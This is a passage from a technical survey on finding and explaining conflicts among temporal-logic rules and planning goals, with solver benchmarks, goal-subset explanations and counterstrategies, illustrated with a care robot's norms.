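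Whether to replace an occurrence of a subformula with true or false depends on its polarity, which is positive if the occurrence lies inside an even number of negations (including none) and negative if the number is odd. The left side of an arrow counts as one negation, because φ → ψ means ¬φ ∨ ψ. The operators ∧, ∨, X, G, F and U leave polarity unchanged. Replacing a positive occurrence with true, or a negative one with false, can only make the whole formula easier to satisfy. If the rules still conflict after such a replacement, the remaining parts are therefore enough to cause the conflict.

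| Part | Polarity | Replacement | Effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inBedroom in r1 | negative | false | r1 no longer forbids anything | keep |
| lightsDim | positive | true | the conflict remains | drop |
| ¬talking | positive | true | the robot may talk in a dim bedroom | keep |
| announced | positive | true | the conflict remains | drop |
| inBedroom in r2 | positive | true | the robot may talk in the corridor instead | keep |
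| talking in r2 | positive | true | the robot may visit a bedroom in silence | keep |

The result is r2 together with G(inBedroom → (true ∧ ¬talking ∧ true)), which simplifies to G(inBedroom → ¬talking). This is a syntax-tree core, named after the tree that shows how a formula is built from its parts. It is minimal if every further replacement removes the conflict.

Replacing ¬talking with false, the wrong constant, would turn r1 into a ban on entering bedrooms at all. That ban also clashes with r2, so the test would wrongly suggest that ¬talking was irrelevant.

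None of the care robot's original five norms has unneeded parts in this sense. For example, the deadline n1 lists four alternatives joined by "or", so replacing any of them with true would satisfy the norm at once. Trimming helps when a norm contains a long list joined by "and".

Schuppan gives an example with requests and grants. One rule requires a grant in each of the three steps after a request, another forbids grants in two consecutive steps, and another forbids grants after a cancellation until a "go" arrives. An engineer wants to know whether a request can ever occur. It can't, because the second grant already breaks the ban on consecutive grants. The core leaves out the whole rule about cancellations and the third grant, which is part of the first rule.

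Trimming helps more with the specification of a two-floor lift, where an engineer asks whether somebody can press the upper floor's button at step 1. The conflict involves only three fragments of the specification: the button starts unpressed, step 0 is the lift's turn and not the users', and an unpressed button stays unpressed during the lift's turn. Each fragment is part of a longer line that also covers other things.

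Syntax trees don't always give the finest answer. Take the milder sound norm from the first section, ¬sound U atR, and suppose someone requires a chime at step 0, while the robot is still at the dock. The chime conflicts with the required silence, but not with the duty to reach R eventually. Both parts still stay in the core, because replacing atR by true would satisfy the norm immediately, and replacing ¬sound by true would leave only F atR. In earlier work from 2012, Schuppan compared cores based on syntax trees with cores based on normal forms, on tableaux (tree-shaped searches for a model) and on bounded unrolling. One of the normal-form versions separates the two parts in such cases, because it can replace "until" by a weaker operator that doesn't require the robot to reach R.

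### Getting a core out of a solver

The deletion algorithm can find a syntax-tree core if it removes parts of norms instead of whole norms. It then needs a satisfiability test for every part, and satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for both LTL and LTLf. Schuppan cites a proof that the decision problem for minimal cores in LTL is also PSPACE-complete, so by this measure it is no harder than testing satisfiability. Repeating the test hundreds of times is still slow, which is why researchers have tried to extract a core from a single solver run.

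One method, bounded unrolling, turns temporal rules into propositional ones by giving each fact a separate variable for each step. For a run of three steps, the part of r1 about talking becomes the clause ¬inBedroom₀ ∨ ¬talking₀ and the same clause for steps 1 and 2. Rule r2 becomes the disjunction (inBedroom₀ ∧ talking₀) ∨ (inBedroom₁ ∧ talking₁) ∨ (inBedroom₂ ∧ talking₂). An ordinary propositional solver quickly finds that no assignment satisfies all these formulas.

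To trace the contradiction back to the rules, Roveri and colleagues add a variable aᵢ for each rule φᵢ and give the solver aᵢ → φᵢ, so the rule applies only if its variable is true. The solver assumes all these variables are true. When it finds a contradiction, it returns the assumptions it used, which identify the rules in the core. If n4 were given to the solver with r1 and r2, the returned assumptions need not include n4's variable.

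Rules that can't be satisfied in a run of three steps may still be satisfiable in a run of four. The program therefore increases the length one step at a time, and at each length it also checks whether a longer run could reach a state that it hasn't visited. If none could, the rules are unsatisfiable at every length.

Schuppan's own method uses temporal resolution. Ordinary resolution combines clauses, for example deriving q ∨ r from p ∨ q and ¬p ∨ r. If it derives the empty clause, the original clauses contradict each other. Temporal resolution adds rules for clauses about the next step and about things that must eventually happen. Schuppan extended the solver TRP++ to record which clauses each new clause came from. Following this record back from the empty clause leads to the original clauses used in the proof. Roughly speaking, r1 supplies three clauses, ¬inBedroom ∨ lightsDim, ¬inBedroom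 ∨ ¬talking and ¬inBedroom ∨ announced, and the proof uses only the one about talking. The program then translates the result back into r1 with the other two requirements replaced by true, since users will recognise their own formula more easily than the solver's clauses. In Schuppan's experiments, the cores were often much smaller than the original formulas, and extracting them took an acceptable amount of extra time and memory.

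TRP++ works on endless runs, but rules that can all be obeyed on an endless run can conflict on a finite one. A robot might have to visit the kitchen at least once, eventually go to the dock after every kitchen visit, and eventually go to the kitchen after every dock visit. It can obey all three rules by alternating forever, but any run that ends must break one of them, because no visit follows the last one. To use LTL tools for LTLf, Roveri and colleagues add a fact called end, which becomes true when the run is over and stays true. They rewrite the operators so that steps after the run don't count. For example, G φ becomes G(φ ∨ end), and F φ becomes F(φ ∧ ¬end).

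### Four tools on the same problems

Roveri and colleagues adapted four solvers in this way. Besides bounded unrolling and TRP++, they used binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of all the assignments that satisfy a formula. The program can compute every core at once from such a graph, but it returns only one. The fourth solver, aaltaf, handles LTLf without the translation. It searches for a path to a state where the run may end and uses each dead end to narrow the search. All four versions, even the one built on TRP++, return lists of whole rules, and none guarantees a minimal list.

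The test set had 1,377 unsatisfiable problems in 25 families. Each problem had between 1 and 1,002 rules, with an average of about 98. Each tool had an hour and four gigabytes of memory per problem. The last column of the table shows the number of problems on which no other tool returned a smaller core.

| Tool | Method | Returned a core | Fastest | Smallest core (ties count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
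| aaltaf | direct LTLf search | 1,293 | 1,261 | 681 |
| TRP++ | temporal resolution | 789 | 0 | 680 |
| NuSMV-B | decision diagrams | 248 | 85 | 213 |
| NuSMV-S | bounded unrolling | 44 | 8 | 39 |

No tool solved the remaining 23 problems. The bounded version did badly mainly because it stopped at a length of 50, which left 1,278 problems undecided.

Aaltaf is clearly the tool to try first, but its lead depends partly on the choice of problems. Of the 1,377 problems, 925 come from two families of randomly combined patterns, and aaltaf was fastest on all of them. It was fastest on 336 of the other 452. Decision diagrams tend to grow too large when a problem has many facts. They were fastest on 72 of the 75 counter problems, which have few facts but chains of up to twenty "next" operators.

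When TRP++ returned a core, that core was the smallest found by any tool in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent for aaltaf. The 53 per cent overstates how well aaltaf did, because it was the only tool to answer on at least 273 problems, and its cores for those counted as the smallest by default. An engineer with enough time could run aaltaf and then shorten its core with the deletion algorithm. The smallest cores that the tools found had a median of four rules.

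These figures measure time and the number of rules in a core. No one had to read a core and repair the specification in this study or in the two newer experiments below. Four rules may be easier to understand than 98, but four long temporal formulas can still be too hard to follow, and people often misread even short ones, as the section on user studies describes.

### Turning the rules into an answer set program

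The enumerator of LTLf conflicts from the previous section works by translating the rules into an answer set program. Such a program consists of statements like this one:

`holds(T,X) :- conjunction(X,A,B), holds(T,A), holds(T,B).`

The part before the sign `:-` is true if everything after it is. Here, the formula X holds at step T if X is the conjunction of A and B and both hold at step T. Similar statements cover the other operators. "Choice rules" let the solver choose whether certain facts are true, and "constraints" forbid combinations of facts. An answer set is a set of facts that obeys every statement and contains only facts that some statement supports.

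For LTLf, the choice rules let the solver pick the length of a run, up to a limit k, and the facts that are true at each step. A constraint then rejects every run that doesn't satisfy the formula as a whole. Each answer set is thus a run of at most k steps that satisfies the formula, and if there is no answer set, no such run exists.

To find conflicts, the enumerator gives every rule a switch, and the solver chooses which switches are on. Some selections of switches cannot all be on in any answer set. Ielo, Mazzotta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf Formulae*, the conference version of their work, that the minimal selections of this kind match the minimal conflicts among the rules one to one, provided that k is large enough for every satisfiable selection of rules to have a run of at most k steps. With such a k, the program has an answer set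 for a selection exactly when the rules in it are satisfiable, so the selections with no answer set are exactly the conflicting ones, and the minimal ones also match.

Nobody knows an efficient way to compute the necessary k, so the enumerator starts with a low value. If an ordinary LTLf solver confirms a candidate, it is a real minimal conflict even if k is too small, because every smaller selection already has a short run. But a k that is too small can hide other real conflicts. As long as k is so low that n5 counts as a conflict by itself, no minimal conflict that joins n5 with another norm can appear.

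Ielo and colleagues ran the enumerator on 2,079 unsatisfiable formulas for up to 300 seconds each, and it found every minimal conflict in 1,273 of them. The table shows how much the results differ between families of formulas.

| Family | Formulas | Completely listed | Conflicts found in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| forobots | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| lift specifications | 129 | 129 | 8,310 |
| counters | 76 | 62 | 549 |
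| amba and genbuf | 70 | 8 | 38,166 |
| random patterns | 935 | 286 | 2,994,543 |

In the random families, the program usually found its first conflicts within seconds and kept finding more at a steady rate. An engineer would have to stop it early, since nobody can look through thousands of conflicts for one formula. Ielo and colleagues also compared the program with a general tool that offers TOME, MARCO and ReMUS. Overall, their program listed more conflicts than any of the three, as they had expected, because it is built for LTLf. It also found a single minimal conflict faster than aaltaf found a core that might not be minimal.

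On most of the formulas it finished, the program spent at least as much time checking candidates with the LTLf solver as generating them. Faster answer set solving would therefore have a limited effect on total running time.

### Cores and repairs made of parts

The enumerator of Ielo and colleagues treats rules as indivisible. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Computing Syntax Tree-based Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf Formulas*, use the same kind of encoding for parts of rules. Their example comes from a hospital ward with three rules:

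- Every patient gets at least one visit from a nurse and one update from a doctor: F nurse ∧ F doctor.
- A doctor's update comes in the step after every nurse's visit: G(nurse → X doctor).
- A nurse's visit comes in the step after every doctor's update: G(doctor → X nurse).

Once either event happens, the other must follow, and so on without end, which is impossible in a finite record. There is one minimal conflict among the whole rules, and it has three members. Splitting the rules into parts gives two conflicts, one started by F nurse and the other by F doctor. Fixing the problem in the first rule therefore requires dropping both of its requirements, because either one alone starts the cycle.

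Fionda and colleagues replace an unwanted part with a new fact that occurs nowhere else, which the solver can make true or false at each step. Schuppan's constants give the same answer about whether the conflict remains. Because the new fact occurs only once, it has a single polarity, so making it true everywhere for a positive part, or false everywhere for a negative one, makes the rules at least as easy to satisfy as any other choice of values. With the new fact, the program no longer has to work out polarities.

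Each part of the formula now has its own switch. If a switch is on, the program keeps that part and all the operators above it in the tree, and replaces whatever branches off with new facts. The minimal selections of switches that leave no answer set are the syntax-tree cores. Because conflicts and repairs are dual, the same program also yields minimal correction sets made of parts. For r1 and r2, one of these sets contains only the single occurrence of talking in r1, which is the change the nurse would want to know about.

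Fionda and colleagues tested the method on 2,150 unsatisfiable formulas, with a limit of 120 seconds per task. They compared it with BLACK, an LTLf solver that finds such cores by checking one selection of parts after another. The last two columns of the table cover the 935 random formulas.

| Limit on run length | BLACK found a core | New method found a core | Average time for one core | Median number of cores listed |
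|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 562 | 2,144 | 0.9 s | 3,922 |
| 16 | 563 | 2,141 | 4.0 s | 3,371 |
| 32 | 542 | 2,132 | 7.8 s | 2,312 |
| 64 | 502 | 2,123 | 12.2 s | 1,048 |

The advantage over BLACK is large, but BLACK is easy to beat because it checks selections one by one. Fionda and colleagues didn't compare their method with TRP++, which had been trimming parts of rules for over a decade, though for infinite runs. They also omit the final check that Ielo and colleagues make, so a core found with a limit of eight steps may disappear if the robot can take nine. This does no harm if every task has to end within the limit. Otherwise, an engineer should check the core with an unbounded solver before changing any rule. Fixing the limit in advance also makes the problem easier in theory, since satisfiability drops from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete.

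The number of cores can also overstate the number of faults. Each of the 38 forobots formulas has exactly one minimal conflict among whole rules, yet Fionda and colleagues typically found three syntax-tree cores and one correction set. If there is only one correction set, duality implies that each core has just one member. A formula such as G X φ behaves this way in LTLf, because it requires every step to have a next step and the last step has none. Keeping the X is enough to make the formula impossible to satisfy, and so is keeping any single part below it, so this one fault can produce several minimal cores. The forobots formulas seem likely to fail for the same reason, since they come from a collection written for endless runs. If so, replacing X with the weak next operator N would fix them.

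## Conflicts that arise only in a particular situation: goal subsets in planning

The care robot's five norms would pass every test in the previous section, because they conflict only when combined with the map and the facts of the day. A designer could write the map and the facts as formulas too, as De Giacomo and Vardi do, and give everything to an LTLf solver. Alternatively, the designer could leave them in a planner's own model and use the planner as the yes/no test. The planner would then answer "yes" by finding a plan, but would have to prove that no plan exists to answer "no".

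### Norms as optional goals

An ordinary planner treats all its goals as compulsory, so one unreachable goal makes the whole task fail. Oversubscription planning is for tasks where the budget is too small for everything. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, define such a task as a tuple (V, A, c, I, G_hard, G_soft, b):

- V is a set of variables, such as the robot's position, and a state gives each of them a value.
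- A is a set of actions, each with a precondition and an effect, and c gives the cost of each action.
- I is the initial state.
- G_hard contains the facts that must be true at the end.
- G_soft contains the facts that somebody would like to be true at the end.
- b is the most that a plan may cost.

A plan is a sequence of actions that starts in I, costs at most b and ends with every hard goal true. It may miss any or all of the soft goals.

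For the care robot, the five norms are soft goals, there are no hard goals, and each move or wait uses one step of the budget. With a budget of ten steps, the minimal conflicts are {n1, n5} and {n1, n2, n3}, as before. If the home makes delivery compulsory, however late, and the battery lasts only six steps, a third conflict appears, {n2, n3, n5}, even though the five norms are unchanged. A robot that is at the dock at step 3 has three steps left, and the long way takes four, so it has to use the bedroom or the corridor.

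Fuel has the same effect in an example from Eifler and colleagues, where a truck has to deliver three packages. With 13 units of fuel, it can deliver any two of them but not all three, a conflict that disappears with 16 units.

In most work on oversubscription planning, each soft goal has a reward, and the planner looks for the plan with the highest total. Eifler and colleagues leave the rewards out because people often can't state their preferences precisely before they have seen some plans. In their approach, the user looks at a sample plan, asks why it misses certain goals, and then decides which goals the next plan must reach.

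### Turning norms into goals

Soft goals are facts about the last state, but most norms concern the whole run. A robot that ends up in R may or may not have crossed a wet floor on the way, so the state has to record whether it did.

A simple flag is enough for properties that depend only on which actions a plan uses. Eifler and colleagues add one flag for each relevant set of actions. The flag starts off, and any action in the set switches it on. The norm n4 then becomes the goal that the flag for playing sound is still off at the end of the plan. Flags also work for n2 and n3 as long as the bedroom stays occupied and the floor stays wet, because breaking either norm then requires a particular action, entering the bedroom or the corridor.

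A flag doesn't record when something happened, so it can't express n1 or n5. For such norms, *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues) turns an LTLf formula into an automaton, a device with finitely many states that reads the run one step at a time. The automaton for n1 counts the steps while the robot is away from R. It moves to a "kept" state if the robot reaches R by step 3 and to a "broken" state if not, and then stays in that state. The program adds the automaton's state to the planner's variables, and the soft goal is that the automaton ends in an accepting state, here "kept". The planner has to continue after the robot breaks a norm, because the robot may still be able to meet the others, so the automaton needs the "broken" state.

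### From conflicts to answers

A minimal unsolvable goal subset (MUGS) is a minimal conflict among soft goals. No plan achieves all of them, but if any one is dropped, some plan achieves the rest.

The nurse, however, asks about a particular plan, and she expects an answer of the form "achieving all of X excludes achieving all of Y". Let X and Y be sets of soft goals with no member in common. The sentence means that every plan that achieves all of X misses at least one member of Y. This is true exactly when X ∪ Y is unsolvable, meaning that no plan achieves all the goals in it. Shrinking X makes the sentence more informative because it then rests on a weaker assumption, and shrinking Y does so because it narrows down what the plan must miss. When neither set can shrink further without making the sentence false, X ∪ Y is a MUGS. One MUGS therefore covers all the ways of dividing its members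 between X and Y. If X must contain at least one norm, {n1, n2, n3} can be divided in seven ways and {n1, n5} in three.

As with minimal conflicts in general, a selection of goals is solvable exactly when it contains no MUGS.

The doctoral thesis *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning* (Eifler, 2025) gives the exact rule for answering the nurse's question. Let Q be the norms that the nurse asks about, all of which the plan breaks. The program takes each MUGS whose members are all either in Q or met by the plan, removes the members of Q, and keeps only the remainders that contain no other remainder. For a plan to meet every norm in Q, the nurse must give up at least one norm from each of these remainders.

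Suppose the robot waited at the dock and she asks, "Why didn't you deliver on time?" Q is {n1}, and removing n1 from the two conflicts leaves {n5} and {n2, n3}. The robot can reply, "Because you would have had to give up n5 and either n2 or n3." The table adds questions about the other plans from the first section.

| Plan | Norms in the question | Remainders | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at D | n1 | {n5} and {n2, n3} | give up n5, and one of n2 and n3 |
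| Through the bedroom | n2 | {n1, n3} | give up n1 or n3 |
| Through the bedroom | n2 and n5 | {n1} | give up n1 |
| Long way round at once | n5 | none | nothing to give up |
| Long way round at once | n1 and n5 | the empty set | no plan meets both |

In the third row, the conflict over the routes also leaves {n1, n3}, but giving up n1 already resolves it. In the fourth row, the robot broke n5 unnecessarily because Eifler's planner aims only at the hard goals and the soft goals that the user has insisted on. It may reach other soft goals by chance, and it may miss some that it could have reached without giving up any other goal.

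Other researchers answer such questions by producing one alternative plan that does what the user asked for and comparing it with the original. Eifler and colleagues object that the two plans may differ in ways unrelated to the question. A nurse who is shown only the bedroom plan as the alternative to waiting might conclude that punctual delivery always disturbs a resident, although the corridor plan disturbs no one. An answer built from MUGS holds for every punctual plan but doesn't show her what any of them looks like, so there is a case for giving her an example plan as well.

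### Searching the goal sets or the states

Eifler and colleagues first computed all minimal unsolvable goal subsets (MUGS) by testing one goal set after another. One method, "weakening", starts with the full set and calls a planner. If no plan exists, it tries every subset with one goal fewer. If a plan exists, it need not test that set's subsets. The other method, "strengthening", starts from the empty set and adds goals to each set until it is unsolvable.

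Weakening takes 13 planner calls for the care robot and strengthening takes 24, but weakening isn't necessarily faster, because ten of its calls need a proof that no plan exists, one for each core. Strengthening needs only two such proofs, one for each minimal conflict, and its other 22 calls all find a plan. In Eifler's experiments with an ordinary planner, the average call under strengthening took as little as a tenth of the time it took under weakening.

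Both methods repeat a lot of work because the planner explores the same building again for each list of goals. The two later methods explore it only once.

The symbolic method computes every state the robot can reach within the budget and stores them in a binary decision diagram, the compact kind of graph that one of the LTLf solvers in the previous section used. The program still goes through the goal sets, but to test {n1, n3} it now only has to check whether the diagram contains a state where both goals are true.

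The single-pass method searches the states one by one and keeps a list of the largest goal sets it has reached so far. In the care home, the final list is {n2, n3, n4, n5} from waiting, {n1, n3, n4} from the bedroom and {n1, n2, n4} from the corridor. The norms missing from each set form a minimal correction set, and the minimal hitting sets of these three correction sets are the two MUGS.

The search can skip any state that can't lead to a new combination. Suppose it has already recorded the waiting plan and reaches a state where the robot has made one move along the long way. The robot can't reach R by step 3, so it can meet at most n2, n3, n4 and n5, a combination already on the list. The program can determine this without searching further by using a lower bound on the cost of reaching each goal separately. The bound must never exceed the true cost, or the search could skip a state that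 leads to a new combination.

### How large a task the methods can handle

Eifler tested the methods on 1,443 tasks from the International Planning Competition. She made every goal optional and set the budget at 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the cost of the best known plan for the full set of goals. The table shows the number of tasks for which each method found every MUGS within 30 minutes, using at most four gigabytes of memory.

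| Method | 25% budget | 50% budget | 75% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening, separate planner calls | 742 | 555 | 483 |
| Strengthening, separate planner calls | 895 | 644 | 534 |
| Weakening, symbolic | 956 | 806 | 717 |
| Strengthening, symbolic | 1,083 | 836 | 710 |
| Single pass over the states | 1,116 | 859 | 719 |

The single-pass figures are for one way of computing the lower bounds, which did well at all three budgets. With it, the single pass finished 77 per cent of the tasks at the smallest budget and 50 per cent at the largest. A larger budget lets the robot reach more states, so the search takes longer even though the robot has to drop fewer goals. The totals don't show how the results differ between small and large sets of goals. Eifler suggests the symbolic method for up to about 15 goals and the single pass for more.

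Half of the tasks that she could compare across all three budgets had no more than about six MUGS, few enough for a person to read. Others had far too many, including 74,613 in a task where a robot carries balls between rooms. A long list can have a simple cause, as with the ten patient visits in the section on algorithms. In a card-game task from the 2020 experiments, the player can finish any two of four suits but not three, so every set of three suits is a MUGS. Eifler and colleagues remark that "it is only possible to finish two card suits" would be a better explanation than the list, and they leave detecting such patterns automatically to future work.

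Finding all the conflicts was about as hard as finding one plan that achieves as many goals as possible. Eifler compared her methods with the leading planner for that problem. Her best method solved 57 more tasks at the smallest budget and 54 more at the middle one, but 29 fewer at the largest.

The goals in these tasks were plain facts, such as a package being in a certain place. Temporal norms are harder to handle. Eifler and colleagues tested the symbolic method on four kinds of task with between one and ten temporal properties, such as the order in which the robot achieves its goals. The table shows how many tasks of each kind the method finished.

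| Kind of task | 1 property | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 10 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Delivering packages with limited fuel | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Planetary rovers | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Buying goods at several markets | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

They call the analysis reasonably effective for up to four or five properties. That seems generous for three of the four kinds of task, since the method finished only two tasks of each kind when there were four properties. But they deliberately made the tasks large enough to be difficult, and a version of the single-pass search finished nine or ten of the rover tasks at every number of properties. Properties that flags can express were much easier to analyze, and writing them as temporal formulas instead added little to the running time. A designer should still use a flag when it can express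 the norm, if only because the automaton brings no benefit there.

When computing the full list of MUGS takes too long, a program can answer a single question instead. It treats the norms in the question as hard goals and looks for the MUGS among the rest. With n1 as a hard goal, four soft goals remain, and their MUGS are {n5} and {n2, n3}, which answers the question about late delivery. Eifler and colleagues found that this computation becomes easier as the question mentions more goals. But the nurse has to wait for the program, whereas with a complete list prepared in advance, the answer takes only a few set operations.

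### Looking only at plans close to a learned policy

In *Iterative Oversubscription Planning with Goal-Conflict Explanations* (2024), Eifler, Fišer and colleagues gave up exactness to handle large tasks. They first trained a neural network policy to choose a suitable action in each state. The program then considers only plans within a set radius of this policy. In one version, the radius is the number of times a plan may depart from the policy's first choice. In the other, it is how much less probable an action may be than the first choice.

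Leaving out plans can't make a real conflict disappear, but it can create false ones. Suppose the policy sends the care robot down the corridor to R, and the radius is zero. The robot can then only follow the policy and stop at some point. It can't wait at the dock until step 3, so n5 looks impossible to obey even by itself. It also can't use the bedroom, so n1 and n3 seem to clash. With a radius of three, the robot can wait three times or choose the bedroom, and the program finds exactly the two real conflicts.

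Eifler and colleagues change the wording of the answer to allow for this. The robot would tell the nurse that delivering on time means either giving up n3 or departing from the policy by more than the radius. She can then ask for a larger radius, though the result will take longer.

A conflict found within a radius isn't always part of a real one, although they also state that it is. If the policy plays a chime before the robot sets off, every punctual plan at radius zero breaks n4. The program then reports {n1, n4}, although n4 belongs to no real conflict. The nurse might then allow noise at night and gain nothing from it.

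The experiments covered 12 kinds of task, including a new one about unloading aircraft parts at Airbus, and measured the share of all goal combinations that each method had shown to be achievable. The baseline was an ordinary single-pass search that stopped when time ran out. On tasks small enough for an exact answer, the baseline approached the true share faster in 9 of the 12 kinds. The policy helped more on larger tasks. In four kinds, the version that counts departures reached more than twice the baseline's share after 30 minutes. The true share for those tasks is unknown, and so is the number of false conflicts that remained. The policy had been trained on some of the test tasks, including 38 per cent of the woodworking tasks, one of the four kinds where it helped most, but on none of the Airbus tasks.

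Later work mostly focuses on how people use these conflicts. Eifler's thesis includes a study in which users with access to the conflicts found better trade-offs, and Fouilhé and colleagues use them to let people explore plans through conversation. The thesis also addresses how much more time or battery would end a conflict, which the nurse would probably ask next. A later section covers this along with other possible changes.

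### A timeout is not a conflict

At the largest budget, the single-pass method failed to finish 724 of the 1,443 tasks. These failures do not show which goals conflict. A planner shows that a set of goals is unsolvable only by ruling out every plan within the budget, which it has not done if it runs out of time or memory.

The difference matters because one mistaken "no" can make the list of conflicts wrong. Suppose the single-pass search stops after it has recorded {n2, n3, n4, n5} from waiting and {n1, n2, n4} from the corridor, but before it has tried the bedroom. The norms missing from these sets are {n1} and {n3, n5}, so the program computes {n1, n3} and {n1, n5} as the conflicts. {n1, n5} is a real conflict, but {n1, n3} is not. Including {n1, n3} also keeps the real conflict {n1, n2, n3} off the list, because it contains {n1, n3} and so no longer looks minimal. From {n1, n3}, the nurse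 would wrongly conclude that punctual delivery always means crossing the wet floor.

The achievable sets are reliable even when the search stops early, because the program has a plan for each of them. A repair based on such a set will work, though it may give up more norms than necessary. The conflicts are only candidates, but the program can test each one separately, which is easier than completing the list. For {n1, n3}, the planner would find the bedroom route, showing that the conflict is false. The same test is worth running on conflicts found near a learned policy.

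Confirming that {n1, n5} is a conflict still requires a search that rules out every plan meeting both norms. This takes almost no time in the care home, but in a hospital with hundreds of rooms the planner might never finish. If the search is cut short, the robot should tell the nurse that it found no such plan in the time it had, not that none exists.

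## Showing how the surroundings can defeat the robot

In a care home, the residents act too. In the first section, n1, n2 and n3 (deliver by step 3, no occupied bedrooms, no wet floors) became unrealizable because a resident might walk into the empty bedroom. The robot had to move before it knew what the resident would do. Suppose now that in each step the robot sees whether the bedroom is occupied before it moves, and that somebody may enter or leave at any step. The corridor is still wet.

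The norms are still satisfiable but unrealizable. To reach R by step 3, the robot has to be in the bedroom at step 1 or step 2. If somebody enters the bedroom at step 1 and stays, it is occupied at both steps, so looking first doesn't help.

The only minimal conflict is {n1, n2, n3}, the same list the nurse heard about the routes when the bedroom was occupied all day. This time she can look through the bedroom door, see an empty room and reasonably conclude that the robot is wrong. The list contains only rules, so it doesn't include the reason for the failure, which is something a resident might do. A counterstrategy provides that reason by describing how the surroundings can behave to force the robot to break its specification, whatever it does. Here the counterstrategy is "somebody enters the bedroom at step 1 and stays".

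Knowing the event also suggests a remedy that leaves the norms unchanged. Suppose the bedroom is guaranteed never to be occupied at two consecutive steps. If the robot finds the bedroom empty at step 1, it goes in. Otherwise it waits, goes in at step 2 and reaches R at step 3, just in time.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Deciding whether the robot has a strategy for arbitrary temporal rules can take doubly exponential time. Most of the tools below therefore use GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity(1), a fragment of LTL for endless runs. A GR(1) specification has the form "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold", where the assumptions describe the surroundings and the guarantees constrain the robot. The table sorts the care home's formulas into the three kinds that GR(1) allows.

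| Kind | Assumptions about the surroundings | Guarantees by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial (true at step 0) | the bedroom is empty and the corridor is wet | the robot is at D |
| Safety (G, about the current and next step) | the corridor stays wet; G(occupied → X ¬occupied) | n2, n3 and the map |
| Justice (G F, true again and again) | G F ¬occupied | G F atR |

The formula G(occupied → X ¬occupied) expresses the assumption that whenever the bedroom is occupied, it is empty at the next step. G F ¬occupied is a weaker assumption, that the bedroom always becomes empty again eventually. A resident could satisfy it and still sit in the bedroom until after step 3, so it doesn't help with n1. G F atR requires delivery without a deadline, which the robot can achieve by reaching R and staying there.

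To express the deadline in n1, the designer adds a step counter and a flag that switches on when the robot reaches R. The norm then becomes a safety guarantee that the flag is on when the counter reads 3.

Assumptions need care, because the robot also satisfies an "if" formula when the "if" part is false. Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem, in *Debugging Formal Specifications*, point out that replacing any assumption with "false" makes every specification realizable. Raman and Kress-Gazit, in *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors*, for example, give a robot the assumption that a whistle sounds and doesn't sound at the same time. The program still returns a controller, which keeps the robot standing in the porch permanently, although one of the robot's rules bans the porch.

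### Solving the game

To decide whether the robot has a strategy, a program treats the specification as a game. In each step, the surroundings move first and then the robot moves. For safety rules, the program works backwards from positions where the robot has lost. The table shows this for the care home, listing each position after both sides have moved.

| Position | Without the promise | With the promise |
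|---|---|---|
| Step 2, robot at D | lost, since R is two moves away | lost |
| Step 1, robot at D, bedroom occupied | lost, since the resident may stay | won, since the bedroom must be empty at step 2 |
| Step 1, robot at D, bedroom empty | lost, since somebody may come in | lost, since somebody may come in |
| Step 0, robot at D, bedroom empty | lost | won |

The third row shows why the robot must go in at once if it finds the bedroom empty at step 1. The promise allows somebody to come in at step 2, and if the robot is still at the dock by then, it has no other chance.

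The promise does not help a robot that has to move before it looks. If the robot enters the bedroom at step 1, somebody may come in at the same step. If it waits, somebody may stay out at step 1 and come in at step 2.

Justice goals take more work, because no single position shows that the robot has failed to reach something "again and again". Let Gⱼ be the states where the robot's j-th recurring goal is true, and Aᵢ the states where the i-th recurring assumption is true. Let force(S) be the states from which the robot can make sure that the next state is in S, however the surroundings move. Könighofer and colleagues give the set W of states from which the robot can win, which in this notation is:

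W = νZ. ⋂ⱼ μY. ⋃ᵢ νX. (Gⱼ ∩ force(Z)) ∪ force(Y) ∪ (¬Aᵢ ∩ force(X))

The program computes ν by starting with all states and discarding some until nothing changes, and μ by starting with none and adding some until nothing changes. The robot wins from a state if, for each goal, it can always do at least one of the things in brackets. It may already be at the goal and able to move to another winning state (Z), where it can turn to the next goal. It may be able to get a step closer to the goal (Y), or to remain where some recurring assumption is false (X). If it remains there forever, the surroundings have broken the assumption, so the specification as a whole is true.

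Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, report that this computation takes time proportional to (mnΣ)³ in the worst case, where m and n are the numbers of recurring assumptions and goals and Σ is the number of states. This is far faster than doubly exponential time, but Σ doubles with every fact the designer adds, so twenty facts already give about a million states.

From every state outside W, the surroundings can defeat the robot. Könighofer and colleagues build the counterstrategy from the intermediate sets that the program produces while computing W. Its small memory records which goal to keep the robot from reaching and which recurring assumption must come true next. The surroundings make the assumptions true in turn, over and over, while the robot never reaches that goal.

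### From a counterstrategy to a single course of events

A counterstrategy can be hard to read, because each move by the surroundings may depend on what the robot has done before. Könighofer and colleagues therefore first compute an unrealizable core, a subset of the guarantees that no strategy can meet in full, and then build a counterstrategy only for that core. That counterstrategy also defeats the robot under the full set of guarantees, because behaviour that forces the robot to break one of n1, n2 and n3 forces it to break a rule in any longer list that contains them.

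In their experience, shortening the list of rules often made the explanation harder to follow, because the robot then has more permitted moves and the user has to see why each one fails. They therefore also remove the robot's irrelevant signals. If n4 were on the care robot's list, the core would leave out both n4 and the loudspeaker, so the nurse would not have to consider whether a chime might help. But they keep every assumption. Without the home's promise, for example, the counterstrategy could include a long stay in the bedroom that the home had ruled out.

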